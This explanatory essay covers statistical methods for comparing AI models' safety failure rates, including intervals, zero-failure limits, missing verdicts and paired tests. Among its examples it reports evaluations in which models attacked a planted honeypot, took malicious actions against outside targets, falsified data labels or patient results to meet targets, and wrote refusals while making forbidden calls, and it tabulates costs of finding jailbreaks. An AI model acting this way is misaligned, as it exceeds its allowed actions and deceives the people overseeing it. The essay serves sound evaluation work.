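# Comparing the safety of AI models when risk estimates are ranges

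## What a safety score measures and why it is uncertain

A safety test estimates how often an AI model does something unsafe, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent, cheating on a task or exposing a patient's records. The result is usually a failure rate, the share of test cases in which the model did the unsafe thing. Most of these models are large language models, programs that respond to text (the prompt) with text and increasingly operate other software. People who build, buy or regulate the models compare failure rates to decide which model is safer. But each rate comes from a limited number of cases, so it has a margin of error, and two models with different rates may be equally safe.

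Published comparisons were scarce until recently. In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five safety benchmarks (standard tests that many models take) on 24 language models for *HELM Safety*. They noted that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluators were using only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models. Such comparisons are now routine. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five tests into one score to help users and decision-makers choose a model. In the same week, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, held 78 model reports. Its front page listed the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The technology press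 also covers such results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 6 December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The figures of 1.4% and 2.3% are not enough on their own to show whether the two OpenAI models really differ. Readers also need to know how many attempts each figure is based on and how the testers chose those attempts.

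### From test case to failure rate

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark of the same name that has all the usual parts. MLCommons, a nonprofit benchmarking association, hired companies to write 12,000 test prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards ranging from violent crime to unqualified legal advice. It keeps the prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Software sends each prompt to the model and records the response. A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether the response violates a written standard. AILuminate's judge is a panel of language models, and people check a small sample of its verdicts. The score is the share of responses that violate the standard. Twelve violations in 12,000 responses would be 0.1%, roughly the level that MLCommons requires for its top grade. None of the 15 systems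 in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* earned that grade.

Other tests change one or more of these parts. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated workplace software, such as a database of patient records, and tried to talk them into misusing it. Their judge was a set of fixed rules that checked whether the model had called a forbidden function. Judging only the text would have given different results, because all six models sometimes wrote a refusal and made the forbidden call in the same run. When the test cases are attempts to make the model misbehave, testers call the failure rate an attack success rate, which means little without the rule for counting a success.

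A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on most tests of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis therefore also measures how often a model answers harmless requests, and combines the two rates in its index.

### The observed rate and the true rate

Suppose an evaluator gives Model A 500 cases and counts 4 failures. The observed rate, 0.8%, is a fact about those 500 responses. The evaluator wants to know the true rate, which is the rate over all the cases that could have come up. The mix of prompts, attackers and settings that supplies the cases is the test distribution. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats evaluation with limited data as a problem of statistical inference about an average over such a distribution, and a failure rate fits the same form:

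true rate = E[f(X, Y)]

Here X is a random case from the test distribution, Y is the model's response to it, f is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is not, and E is the long-run average. Chance affects both which cases come up and how the model responds, since it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The difference between these two sources of chance can matter in practice. A true rate of 1% could mean that one prompt in a hundred always causes a failure, or that every prompt causes a failure one time in a hundred. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the second.

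*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Some evaluators care only about the fixed set. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because it has to account for chance in which questions were included. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the population. The study tested knowledge and reasoning, but the distinction applies directly to safety, where almost all evaluators want to know how a model behaves beyond the particular prompts tested.

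Now add two more invented models. B fails 9 of 500 cases, and C fails none of 100.

| Model | Failures / cases | Point estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 500 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 2.0% |
| B | 9 / 500 | 1.8% | 0.8% to 3.4% |
| C | 0 / 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

The point estimate is the single number a test yields. Evaluators compute the confidence interval with a method that, over repeated samples, produces a range containing the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The upper limit is the top of that range, the highest failure rate consistent with the results at the stated confidence.

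The intervals in the table are Clopper-Pearson or "exact" intervals, which Cartagena and Teixeira also report. A's upper limit, 2.0%, is the true failure rate at which the probability of 4 or fewer failures in 500 cases would be only 2.5%. Its lower limit, 0.2%, is the rate at which 4 or more failures would be equally improbable. C's upper limit is simple to calculate because C had no failures in 100 cases. If C's true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 2.5% when p reaches 3.6%.

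From safest to least safe, the models rank C, A, B by point estimate but A, B, C by upper limit. The orders differ because C was tested on only 100 cases. A model with a true failure rate of 1.8%, the rate observed for B, would get through 100 cases without a failure about one time in six. If C had gone through 500 cases without a failure, its upper limit would be 0.7% and it would rank first on both measures. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five benchmarks in *HELM Safety*, is as small as C's test, with 100 prompts, while the social-bias benchmark in the same collection has 58,492 questions.

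The order of B and C by upper limit also depends on the convention for dividing the allowed error. The intervals above allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. An evaluator concerned only about underestimating the risk can put the whole 5% on the upper side. The upper limits then become 1.8% for A, 3.1% for B and 3.0% for C, which makes B the worst of the three.

The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If evaluators repeated A's test many times, with 500 fresh cases each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain A's true rate. This does not mean that A's true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.2% and 2.0%. That claim requires a credible interval, which starts from an assumption about how plausible the various rates were before the test. Writers do not always keep the two terms separate. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the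 Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluators, uses "confidence interval" even for some ranges that are technically credible intervals.

### What the interval leaves out

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but often they are not. In the test by Cartagena and Teixeira, each model faced 42 attack scenarios, and the plan called for running each scenario 54 times per model, with different wordings and settings and with plain repeats. If a scenario happens to suit one model, that affects all 54 runs. An exact interval that counts the runs as separate cases may be a sound summary of those 42 scenarios, but it will be too narrow for conclusions about attack scenarios in general.

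The calculation also depends on the judge's verdicts being correct. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatically graded tests as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. The judge in such tests is often another language model. If the judge in A's test wrongly flags one safe response in a hundred, it will produce about five false failures over 500 cases, enough to account for all of A's recorded failures.

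Ghosh and colleagues name the choice of prompts, the randomness of responses and the judge's errors as the main sources of uncertainty in AILuminate, and they consider the judge's errors the largest. They designed their judging panel to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it flags many safe responses as unsafe, and the resulting band of error around a score can span more than one grade. They expect much of this error to cancel out, since most of the grades compare a model with a reference system judged by the same panel. That holds only if the panel errs about equally on both. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, however, it often refused to grade harmful text, and it returned usable verdicts on only 73% of the responses that DBRX Instruct, a low-scoring model, gave to one set of harmful prompts. Such failures are most common where the tested model behaves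 worst, so they could distort a comparison instead of cancelling out.

A safety score is also uncertain because the test distribution may be very different from the target distribution, which is the mix of situations we want to draw conclusions about, such as real use after release. AILuminate's prompts are single messages that imitate naive users and users with a basic idea of how to mislead a model. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted the attack to a specific model would get a substantially higher failure rate.

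The order of the models can change along with the rates. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on a benchmark of harmful requests, first with the plain requests and then with attack text that a program had optimised to get past safeguards. Scores, on a scale where 1 is safest, fell by about 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower under attack (0.625 to 0.765). The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's messages, can also change results substantially. When Cartagena and Teixeira tried three versions of it, the share of runs without a forbidden call moved by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Testing A on 50,000 cases instead of 500 would make its interval much narrower, but the interval still wouldn't reflect these effects, because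 the extra cases would come from the same distribution.

### Ranking, progress and release

How much these uncertainties matter depends on what the comparison is for. People compare models to rank many of them, as a buyer or a leaderboard does, to track progress from one version to the next, or to decide whether a model is safe enough to publish, buy or permit. MLCommons intended AILuminate's single overall grade for the last of these uses, and Ghosh and colleagues mean it for non-technical people facing a yes-or-no question.

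Answering one of these questions may not answer another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, complained in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually describe their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor. This can show that the model has improved, but not how it compares with competitors or whether it meets any common standard.

If invented model B is last year's version and A is its replacement, the developer can truthfully announce that observed failures have more than halved. But the two models' intervals overlap between 0.8% and 2.0%, and finding out whether the new version is really safer requires a calculation on the difference between their failure rates.

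In a release decision, each model is compared with a fixed cap. Suppose a regulator requires the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval to be below 2.5%. A meets this requirement, but B and C do not, for different reasons. C has not had enough testing, and a new test of 146 cases without a failure would bring its upper limit under the cap. If B kept failing at 1.8%, it would need a test of about 2,000 cases to pass.

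## What different kinds of range mean

More testing could bring both B and C under the regulator's cap, because their ranges reflect only chance variation in the test results. Other ranges in safety reports don't narrow with more testing, and some give only an upper or lower limit. Readers therefore need to know where a range came from as well as its endpoints.

### Sampling intervals

The ranges for A, B and C are sampling intervals, which narrow as more cases are tested. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases. If A kept failing at 0.8%, its exact 95% interval would shrink from 0.2%–2.0% after 500 cases to 0.5%–1.3% after 2,000 and 0.6%–1.0% after 8,000.

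The square root is easiest to see in the textbook formula, which many evaluators use instead of the exact method:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of cases. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on the theorem for small tests. If there are no failures, the part after the ± sign is zero, so C's result of no failures in 100 cases would produce a range of 0% to 0%, even though 100 cases can't prove that C never fails. One failure in 100 would produce a range of −1.0% to 3.0%, although a rate can't be negative. Both kinds of error occurred when Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to a real benchmark of 20 questions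 on using software tools.

They also simulated models whose true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, gave them tests of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula does far worse on rare failures. With a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of 100-case tests will have no failures, and the formula misses the true rate in all of them, so its intervals contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

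A bigger test does not always fix this. The lower end of the range falls below zero whenever there are one, two or three failures, whether in 100 cases or 100,000. Bowyer and colleagues consider the formula adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but in a safety test the number of failures is a better guide to whether the formula is adequate than the number of cases.

They recommend as replacements either the Wilson interval, an approximate method that works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian credible interval. They find the exact interval somewhat wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for A, since the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both run from 0.3% to 2.0%.

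Statisticians call the starting assumption behind a credible interval a prior. The simplest prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k failures in n cases, the updated plausibilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and its middle 95% is the credible interval.

The prior matters most when there are few failures. C had no failures in 100 cases, so the even prior gives a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 2.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and lowers that upper limit to 1.9%. For A, with 4 failures in 500 cases, switching priors moves the upper limit by only about 0.1 percentage points.

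### Upper limits after zero failures

When a model passes every case, the lower end of the range is zero and only the upper limit is informative. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

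p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which puts C's upper limit at 3%. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If there are no failures, doubling the number of cases halves the limit, which is faster than the square-root rule. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a prominent zero of this kind. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string of text. It planted a second copy of the string in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this decoy, or honeypot, in 55.4% of runs, while Astra attacked it in none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported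 the rates as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, and a later rerun on an updated version of the test gave 59.6% and 0%.

The accounts of the test give percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't apply the rule of three directly, but they can work out a minimum number of runs. In the rerun, Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3% of cases. That requires at least 286 runs, because one success in fewer would have rounded to 0.4% or more. If Astra had at least as many runs, its upper limit was about 1% or lower. OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on the honeypot test. That percentage requires roughly 400 runs or more, which would put the limit at about 0.75% or lower. Both calculations assume independent runs, but even a much higher limit would leave Astra far below Sol on this test.

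OpenAI warns that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, since the test involved only two planted services. Outside testers' results in the same system card support this warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. The 95% interval for 60 in 499 is about 9% to 15%, well above the likely limit from the honeypot test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 500 runs, Apollo would have had a 43% chance of finding no cases.

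Even when a report gives the number of cases, readers have to decide what counts as a case. The system card also covers dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, and reports several zeros for them:

| Test of dots | No failures in | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints | 151 tasks | 2.0% of tasks |
| Bulk malicious emails, counted by run | 100 runs | 3.0% of runs |
| Bulk malicious emails, counted by email | 16,600 emails | 0.02% of emails |
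| Repeatedly refined email, counted by chain of attempts | 100 chains | 3.0% of chains |
| Repeatedly refined email, counted by attempt | 2,638 attempts | 0.1% of attempts |

In the bulk test, each run delivered 166 malicious emails to one agent. The 3.0% limit applies to the chance that an agent falls for at least one email in such a batch. The 0.02% limit applies to a single email and assumes that 166 emails to the same agent provide as much evidence as one email to each of 166 agents. That assumption is doubtful, because an agent that has spotted one attack may be more likely to spot the next.

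### Identification ranges

Suppose a test of 200 runs produces 3 failures, 187 passes and 10 runs with no verdict, perhaps because the software crashed or the judge refused to grade them. If all 10 were safe, the failure rate was 3/200, or 1.5%. If all 10 were failures, it was 13/200, or 6.5%. The evidence allows anything in between:

failure rate = 3/200 + u × 10/200

Here u is the share of unscored runs that were really failures, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range of 1.5% to 6.5% is called an identification range because the data don't identify a single answer, however many cases there are.

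The economist Charles Manski proposed this way of handling missing outcomes in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that collecting data shows how often outcomes are missing but nothing about what those outcomes are. The range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, which is five percentage points here. A test of 20,000 runs with 300 failures and 1,000 unscored runs would have the same range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that such a range is the narrowest possible without further information or assumptions, and that it becomes a single point only when nothing is missing.

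An evaluator who drops the unscored runs will report 3/190, or 1.6%. This assumes that the unscored runs fail at the same rate as the others. That may be reasonable if a power cut stopped them, but not if the judge refuses to grade the most harmful responses. If a judge gave no verdict on a quarter of a model's responses, then without further assumptions the identification range would be 25 percentage points wide.

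Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. Assuming that unscored runs fail at most ten times as often as scored ones lowers the top of the range in the 200-run example from 6.5% to 2.3%. Anyone who doubts the factor of ten can recalculate with another number.

Whether a refusal counts as a missing outcome, a failure or a pass depends on the question. A test of whether models refuse harmful requests would count it as a pass. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether video generators, which can serve as simulators for robots, show the harmful results of dangerous actions such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 42.0% of requests. The main results exclude these refusals and use retried and sometimes reworded requests, which gave Sora 2 a score of 0.43 out of 1. With the original requests, and with refusals counted as failures, its score fell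 to 0.39 and its rank among the six systems stayed the same. The drop was probably small because each score uses the best of eight attempts, so a few refusals often make no difference.

Some outcomes are impossible to observe. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) study simulated patients for clinical trials and ask what share of patients a change of treatment would harm. No real patient can go through the same period under both treatments, so two simulators can agree on every observable risk while one implies that the change harms nobody and the other that it harms a third of patients. Qi and Xiong describe the upper end of such a range as the worst value compatible with the data, "not evidence that this much harm actually occurs". Likewise, the 6.5% in the 200-run example is not evidence that the unscored runs were failures.

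Identification ranges also have sampling error, so Qi and Xiong extend them at both ends. In the example, the lower limit for 3 failures in 200 and the upper limit for 13 in 200 give a total range of 0.3% to 10.9%. With 20,000 runs in the same proportions, the total range would be 1.3% to 6.9%. More runs can bring the ends closer to 1.5% and 6.5% but cannot make the range narrower than that. Errors by the judge also create an identification range. Evaluators can narrow it by measuring how often the judge is wrong, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) describes.

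### Limits from search

An attacker may need only one method that works, so some evaluators measure how hard it is to find one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that get a model to comply with at least 75% of harmful requests in a given domain. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled candidates and 500 that experts had guided on each of four models. They then estimated what a systematic attacker would spend to find one that worked:

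| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline figures use a simpler measure, the average amount spent per working attack across all domains. That average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

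A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed search shows only that finding one takes at least a certain amount of effort, if one exists. Statisticians call a value like ">$14,200" censored, because we know only that the true value is above $14,200. Survival times in medical trials are censored in the same way when patients are still alive at the end, since we know only that they survived at least as long as they were in the trial.

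The $14,200 floor comes from the rule of three. Timm and colleagues estimate an attacker's cost by multiplying the cost of checking one candidate by the number the attacker would have to check before finding one that works. That number is roughly the total number of candidates divided by the number that worked, with a correction for near-duplicates. When none worked, they divide by three instead of zero. The floor therefore depends on the size of the search as well as the model's safeguards. A failed search through twice as many candidates would have doubled the floor.

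The floor is also an average over attackers who search this way. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500. There could also be hundreds of thousands of working attacks even though the search found none. If the 1,000 random candidates were a fair sample, up to 0.3% of the pool of more than 100 million combinations could still work.

Attackers with better methods may pay much less. Although the experts had half as many candidates, they found 385 working attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 from random search, and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 18. They found none on the other two models, which is further evidence that those models are harder to break, but an attacker who spends enough could probably still break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that finding no attacks is "not a certificate of safety" and that FAR.AI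 deliberately held some attacks back. According to Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some.

Two models with the same censored value can have very different true costs. Claude Fable 5 might cost $15,000 to break and GPT-5.6 Sol $15 million, or the reverse, and the table would look the same. In biology, the table doesn't separate any of the four models. Censoring also rules out a simple average across domains, because that would need a number for every cell. Timm and colleagues use medians in their robustness checks, $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these stay the same however high the true cost in biology is.

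### The same endpoints from different evidence

Models D and E, also invented, both have a failure rate range of 1.5% to 6.5%. Model D failed 8 of 238 runs, all of which the judge scored, and its range is an exact 95% confidence interval. Model E failed 3,000 of 200,000 runs, and another 10,000 were unscored. Its range is an identification range, and sampling error adds only about 0.1 percentage points at either end.

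D's evidence points to a rate near the observed 3.4%, and the ends of its range are much less plausible than the middle. Starting from the even prior, there is a 15% probability that D's true failure rate is above 5%. Calculating the same probability for E requires an assumption about the unscored runs, and E's data support a rate of 6% just as well as 3%.

If a buyer will accept at most 5%, D needs more runs. Four times as many, with the same observed failure rate, would narrow its range to 2.3%–4.7%, entirely below the limit. Four times as many runs would not narrow E's range if the judge kept leaving one in twenty unscored. E's evaluators should instead have people grade a random sample of the unscored runs. If they graded 400 and found 20 failures, E's range would shrink to roughly 1.7%–1.9%.

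## Deciding whether one model is safer than another

The buyer in the last example compared each model with a fixed limit. A buyer who wants the safer of two models needs a range for the difference between their failure rates. Comparing the two separate ranges is a poor substitute.

Suppose two more invented models, F and G, take the same test of 500 cases. F fails 20 (4.0%) and G fails 36 (7.2%). The exact 95% intervals are 2.5% to 6.1% for F and 5.1% to 9.8% for G. The test gives some evidence that their true failure rates differ, even though these intervals overlap. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 3% of such tests. Statisticians call this probability a p-value, and by convention they call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

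### Why overlapping intervals mislead

If both true rates were, say, 5.6%, F's result would have to be unusually good and G's unusually bad. Either could easily happen by chance, but both happening together is much less likely.

The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. This is the square-root term in the textbook formula, and it comes to 0.876 percentage points for F and 1.156 for G. The errors in two independent estimates cancel as often as they reinforce each other, so their squares add:

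standard error of the difference = √(0.876² + 1.156²) = 1.45 points

The observed difference is 3.2 points, so its 95% interval is 3.2 ± 1.96 × 1.45, or 0.4 to 6.0 points. The comparison is resolved because this interval excludes zero, meaning the evidence shows, at the stated confidence, which model has the lower failure rate.

Requiring that the separate intervals not overlap amounts to adding the standard errors instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. By that rule, F and G would have to differ by about 4.0 points, although 2.8 is enough for the standard test to find a difference. Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared the two methods for independent estimates in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*. Whenever the intervals don't overlap, the standard test also finds a difference, but it finds many others that the overlap method misses.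 They advise against using overlap for formal tests unless the information needed for the standard test is unavailable.

*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for that situation. If two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and if they overlap by about half the length of one arm, it is about 0.05. The intervals for F and G overlap by 1.0 point, which is about half the length of the arms that face each other (2.1 points each).

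Safety researchers still sometimes mistake overlapping intervals for evidence that two models are comparable. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist harmful requests spread over several messages. One version responded safely 87.6% of the time (± 1.1), against 85.7% (± 1.2) for the strongest competing method. They called the two comparable, partly because the lead was less than two margins of error and the intervals on individual tests overlapped. But the margin of error for the difference in averages is √(1.1² + 1.2²), or 1.6 points, which is smaller than the 1.9-point lead.

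Overlapping intervals don't prove that a difference is real, either. Models A and B, with 4 and 9 failures in 500, also have overlapping intervals, and the interval for their difference, from −0.4 to 2.4 points, includes zero. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the formula is only rough with so few failures, but an exact test also shows no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.26. The developer who replaced B with A has not shown that the new version is safer.

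### Comparing models case by case

The calculation for F and G treated their results as two unrelated samples. In fact both models faced the same 500 cases, so an evaluator can make a paired comparison, which looks at how each case turned out for both:

| | G safe | G failed |
|---|---|---|
| **F safe** | 460 | 20 |
| **F failed** | 4 | 16 |

The 476 cases with the same outcome for both models don't favour either of them. That leaves 24 cases in which only one model failed. If the models were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to count against F as against G, like the toss of a coin. The probability that 4 or fewer of 24 tosses come up heads is

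(1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2²⁴ = 0.00077

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.0015. This calculation is McNemar's exact test. The same data gave a p-value of about 0.03 when the evaluator ignored the pairing.

Pairing also narrows the interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the origin of much current advice on comparing language models, gives the formula

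standard error of the difference = √(SE_F² + SE_G² − 2 × r × SE_F × SE_G)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across cases. It is positive when the models tend to fail on the same cases. For F and G it is 0.57, which reduces the standard error from 1.45 to 0.97 points and the interval to between 1.3 and 5.1 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 1,120 cases per model to be as precise.

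Readers who have only the two totals can't do this, because the result depends on how many failures F and G share. If they had no failures in common, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.04. If G had failed every case that F failed plus 16 others, the p-value would be 0.00003. Miller therefore encourages developers to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. The evaluator usually has the data already. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 study of when models should hand reasoning to software tools, based one comparison on the overall scores of three runs. It notes that McNemar's test on its 5,000 individual cases would be stronger and need no further model calls.

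### When cases come in groups

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 500 cases are really 50 scenarios, each in ten wordings. If the 20 cases that only G failed are all the wordings of two scenarios, and the 4 that only F failed come from one other scenario, then G did worse on two scenarios and F on one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups. For a paired comparison the formula amounts to

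standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (d − d̄))²)

Here d is the difference between the two models on one case, and d̄ is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so cases that deviate in the same direction raise the standard error much more when they are in one group than when they are scattered across groups. In the example, the standard error rises from 0.97 to about 2.9 points, and the interval becomes roughly −2.5 to 8.9. In its summary of the method, Anthropic recommends grouping by whatever unit the evaluator drew at random, such as a passage of text.

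The correction can be large in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on it, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. One would expect an error three times as large if the test had a ninth as many questions, all independent.

Cartagena and Teixeira, who tested models with simulated workplace software, acknowledge that their significance tests treated repeated runs as independent and so understated the error. As a check, they reran the tests using only one randomly chosen run of each configuration. Of the 16 differences between system prompts that were significant in their main analysis, 13 remained significant every time they repeated the check. The smaller sample still included two wordings of each scenario, so the check removed only part of the dependence between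 runs.

Many recent studies use a bootstrap instead of a formula. The evaluator draws a new set of cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models on that set. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Using the same draw for both models preserves the pairing, and drawing whole groups preserves the clustering. In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) built 1,249 test items from 157 recorded agent sessions, so they redrew the sessions rather than the items.

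Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, did the same with 40 scenarios, each in two versions. The scenarios pressure an AI agent to meet a target it can reach only by breaking a rule, such as falsifying patients' test results to fill a clinical trial. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 62.8% of runs (interval 48.7% to 76.2%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8% (30.0% to 57.5%). The intervals overlap, and treating the samples as unrelated gives a margin of error of about 19.4 points for the difference, slightly more than the 19.1-point gap. The paired bootstrap gives an interval of 5.2 to 32.9 points for the difference, which excludes zero and so resolves the comparison. However, Li and colleagues chose which pairs to compare after seeing the results, so the finding is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

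Like the textbook formula, the bootstrap does not give a useful interval when a model has no failures. Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs, so every bootstrap sample also had none and its interval was 0% to 0%. Li and colleagues added an exact upper limit of 8.8%, based on 40 independent scenarios. If they had counted all 80 runs as independent, the limit would have been about 4.5%.

Bootstraps are most useful for measures that have no simple formula. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared the average harm score on each model's worst 5% of prompts. The models' separate intervals overlap for 14 of the 55 pairs, and the paired bootstrap leaves 11 pairs unresolved. Some of the differences found in the other 44 pairs could be false findings unless the evaluator corrects for the number of comparisons.

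### How small a difference a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a difference of a given size if one exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. To be significant, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that size, the test would find it only half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, so

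smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard error

For models F and G, this is 4.1 points without pairing and 2.7 points with pairing. If their true difference is 3.2 points, an unpaired test of 500 cases has about a 60% chance of detecting it, and a paired test has about a 91% chance.

For some comparisons, Cartagena and Teixeira had about 252 runs per group, enough to detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more with 80% power. This limits their test of whether blocking forbidden actions deters models from attempting them. Attempt rates with and without blocking differed by at most 4.5 points for any model, and none of the differences was significant. But the margin of error on such a difference is about 8 points, and more if the runs are correlated. They say in their results section that a smaller deterrent effect may exist, but in their introduction they state that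 models attempt forbidden actions "at the same rate whether or not enforcement is active", which the data can't show.

Evaluators can increase power by adding cases, but because of the square-root rule they may need many more. Without pairing, they would need about 2,000 cases per model to distinguish failure rates of 0.8% and 1.8%, the rates observed for A and B. Running each case several times also helps, but only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in a model's responses but not the randomness in the choice of cases. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

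Lowering a model's temperature makes its responses less random. Li and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, the least random setting. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make results vary more from one question to the next. A model that fails a certain case 40% of the time at its normal temperature may never fail it at temperature 0.

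### Different, equivalent or unresolved

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small, though it is often read as evidence that two models are equally safe. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B both broke the rules in 43.8% of runs, but the interval for the difference runs from −16.2 to +16.2 percentage points. The benchmark could reliably detect a difference between these two models only if it were about 23 points or more, so the comparison is unresolved despite the identical scores.

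Abhishek and colleagues are inconsistent about what overlapping intervals show. In an appendix, they explain that overlap is "not a valid test" of whether two models are equal. But in the main text, they use overlap to sort models into risk tiers and suggest that a buyer may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B have nearly the same harm score, about 3.9, yet the data are consistent with Qwen3's being 0.89 higher, a difference of more than a fifth.

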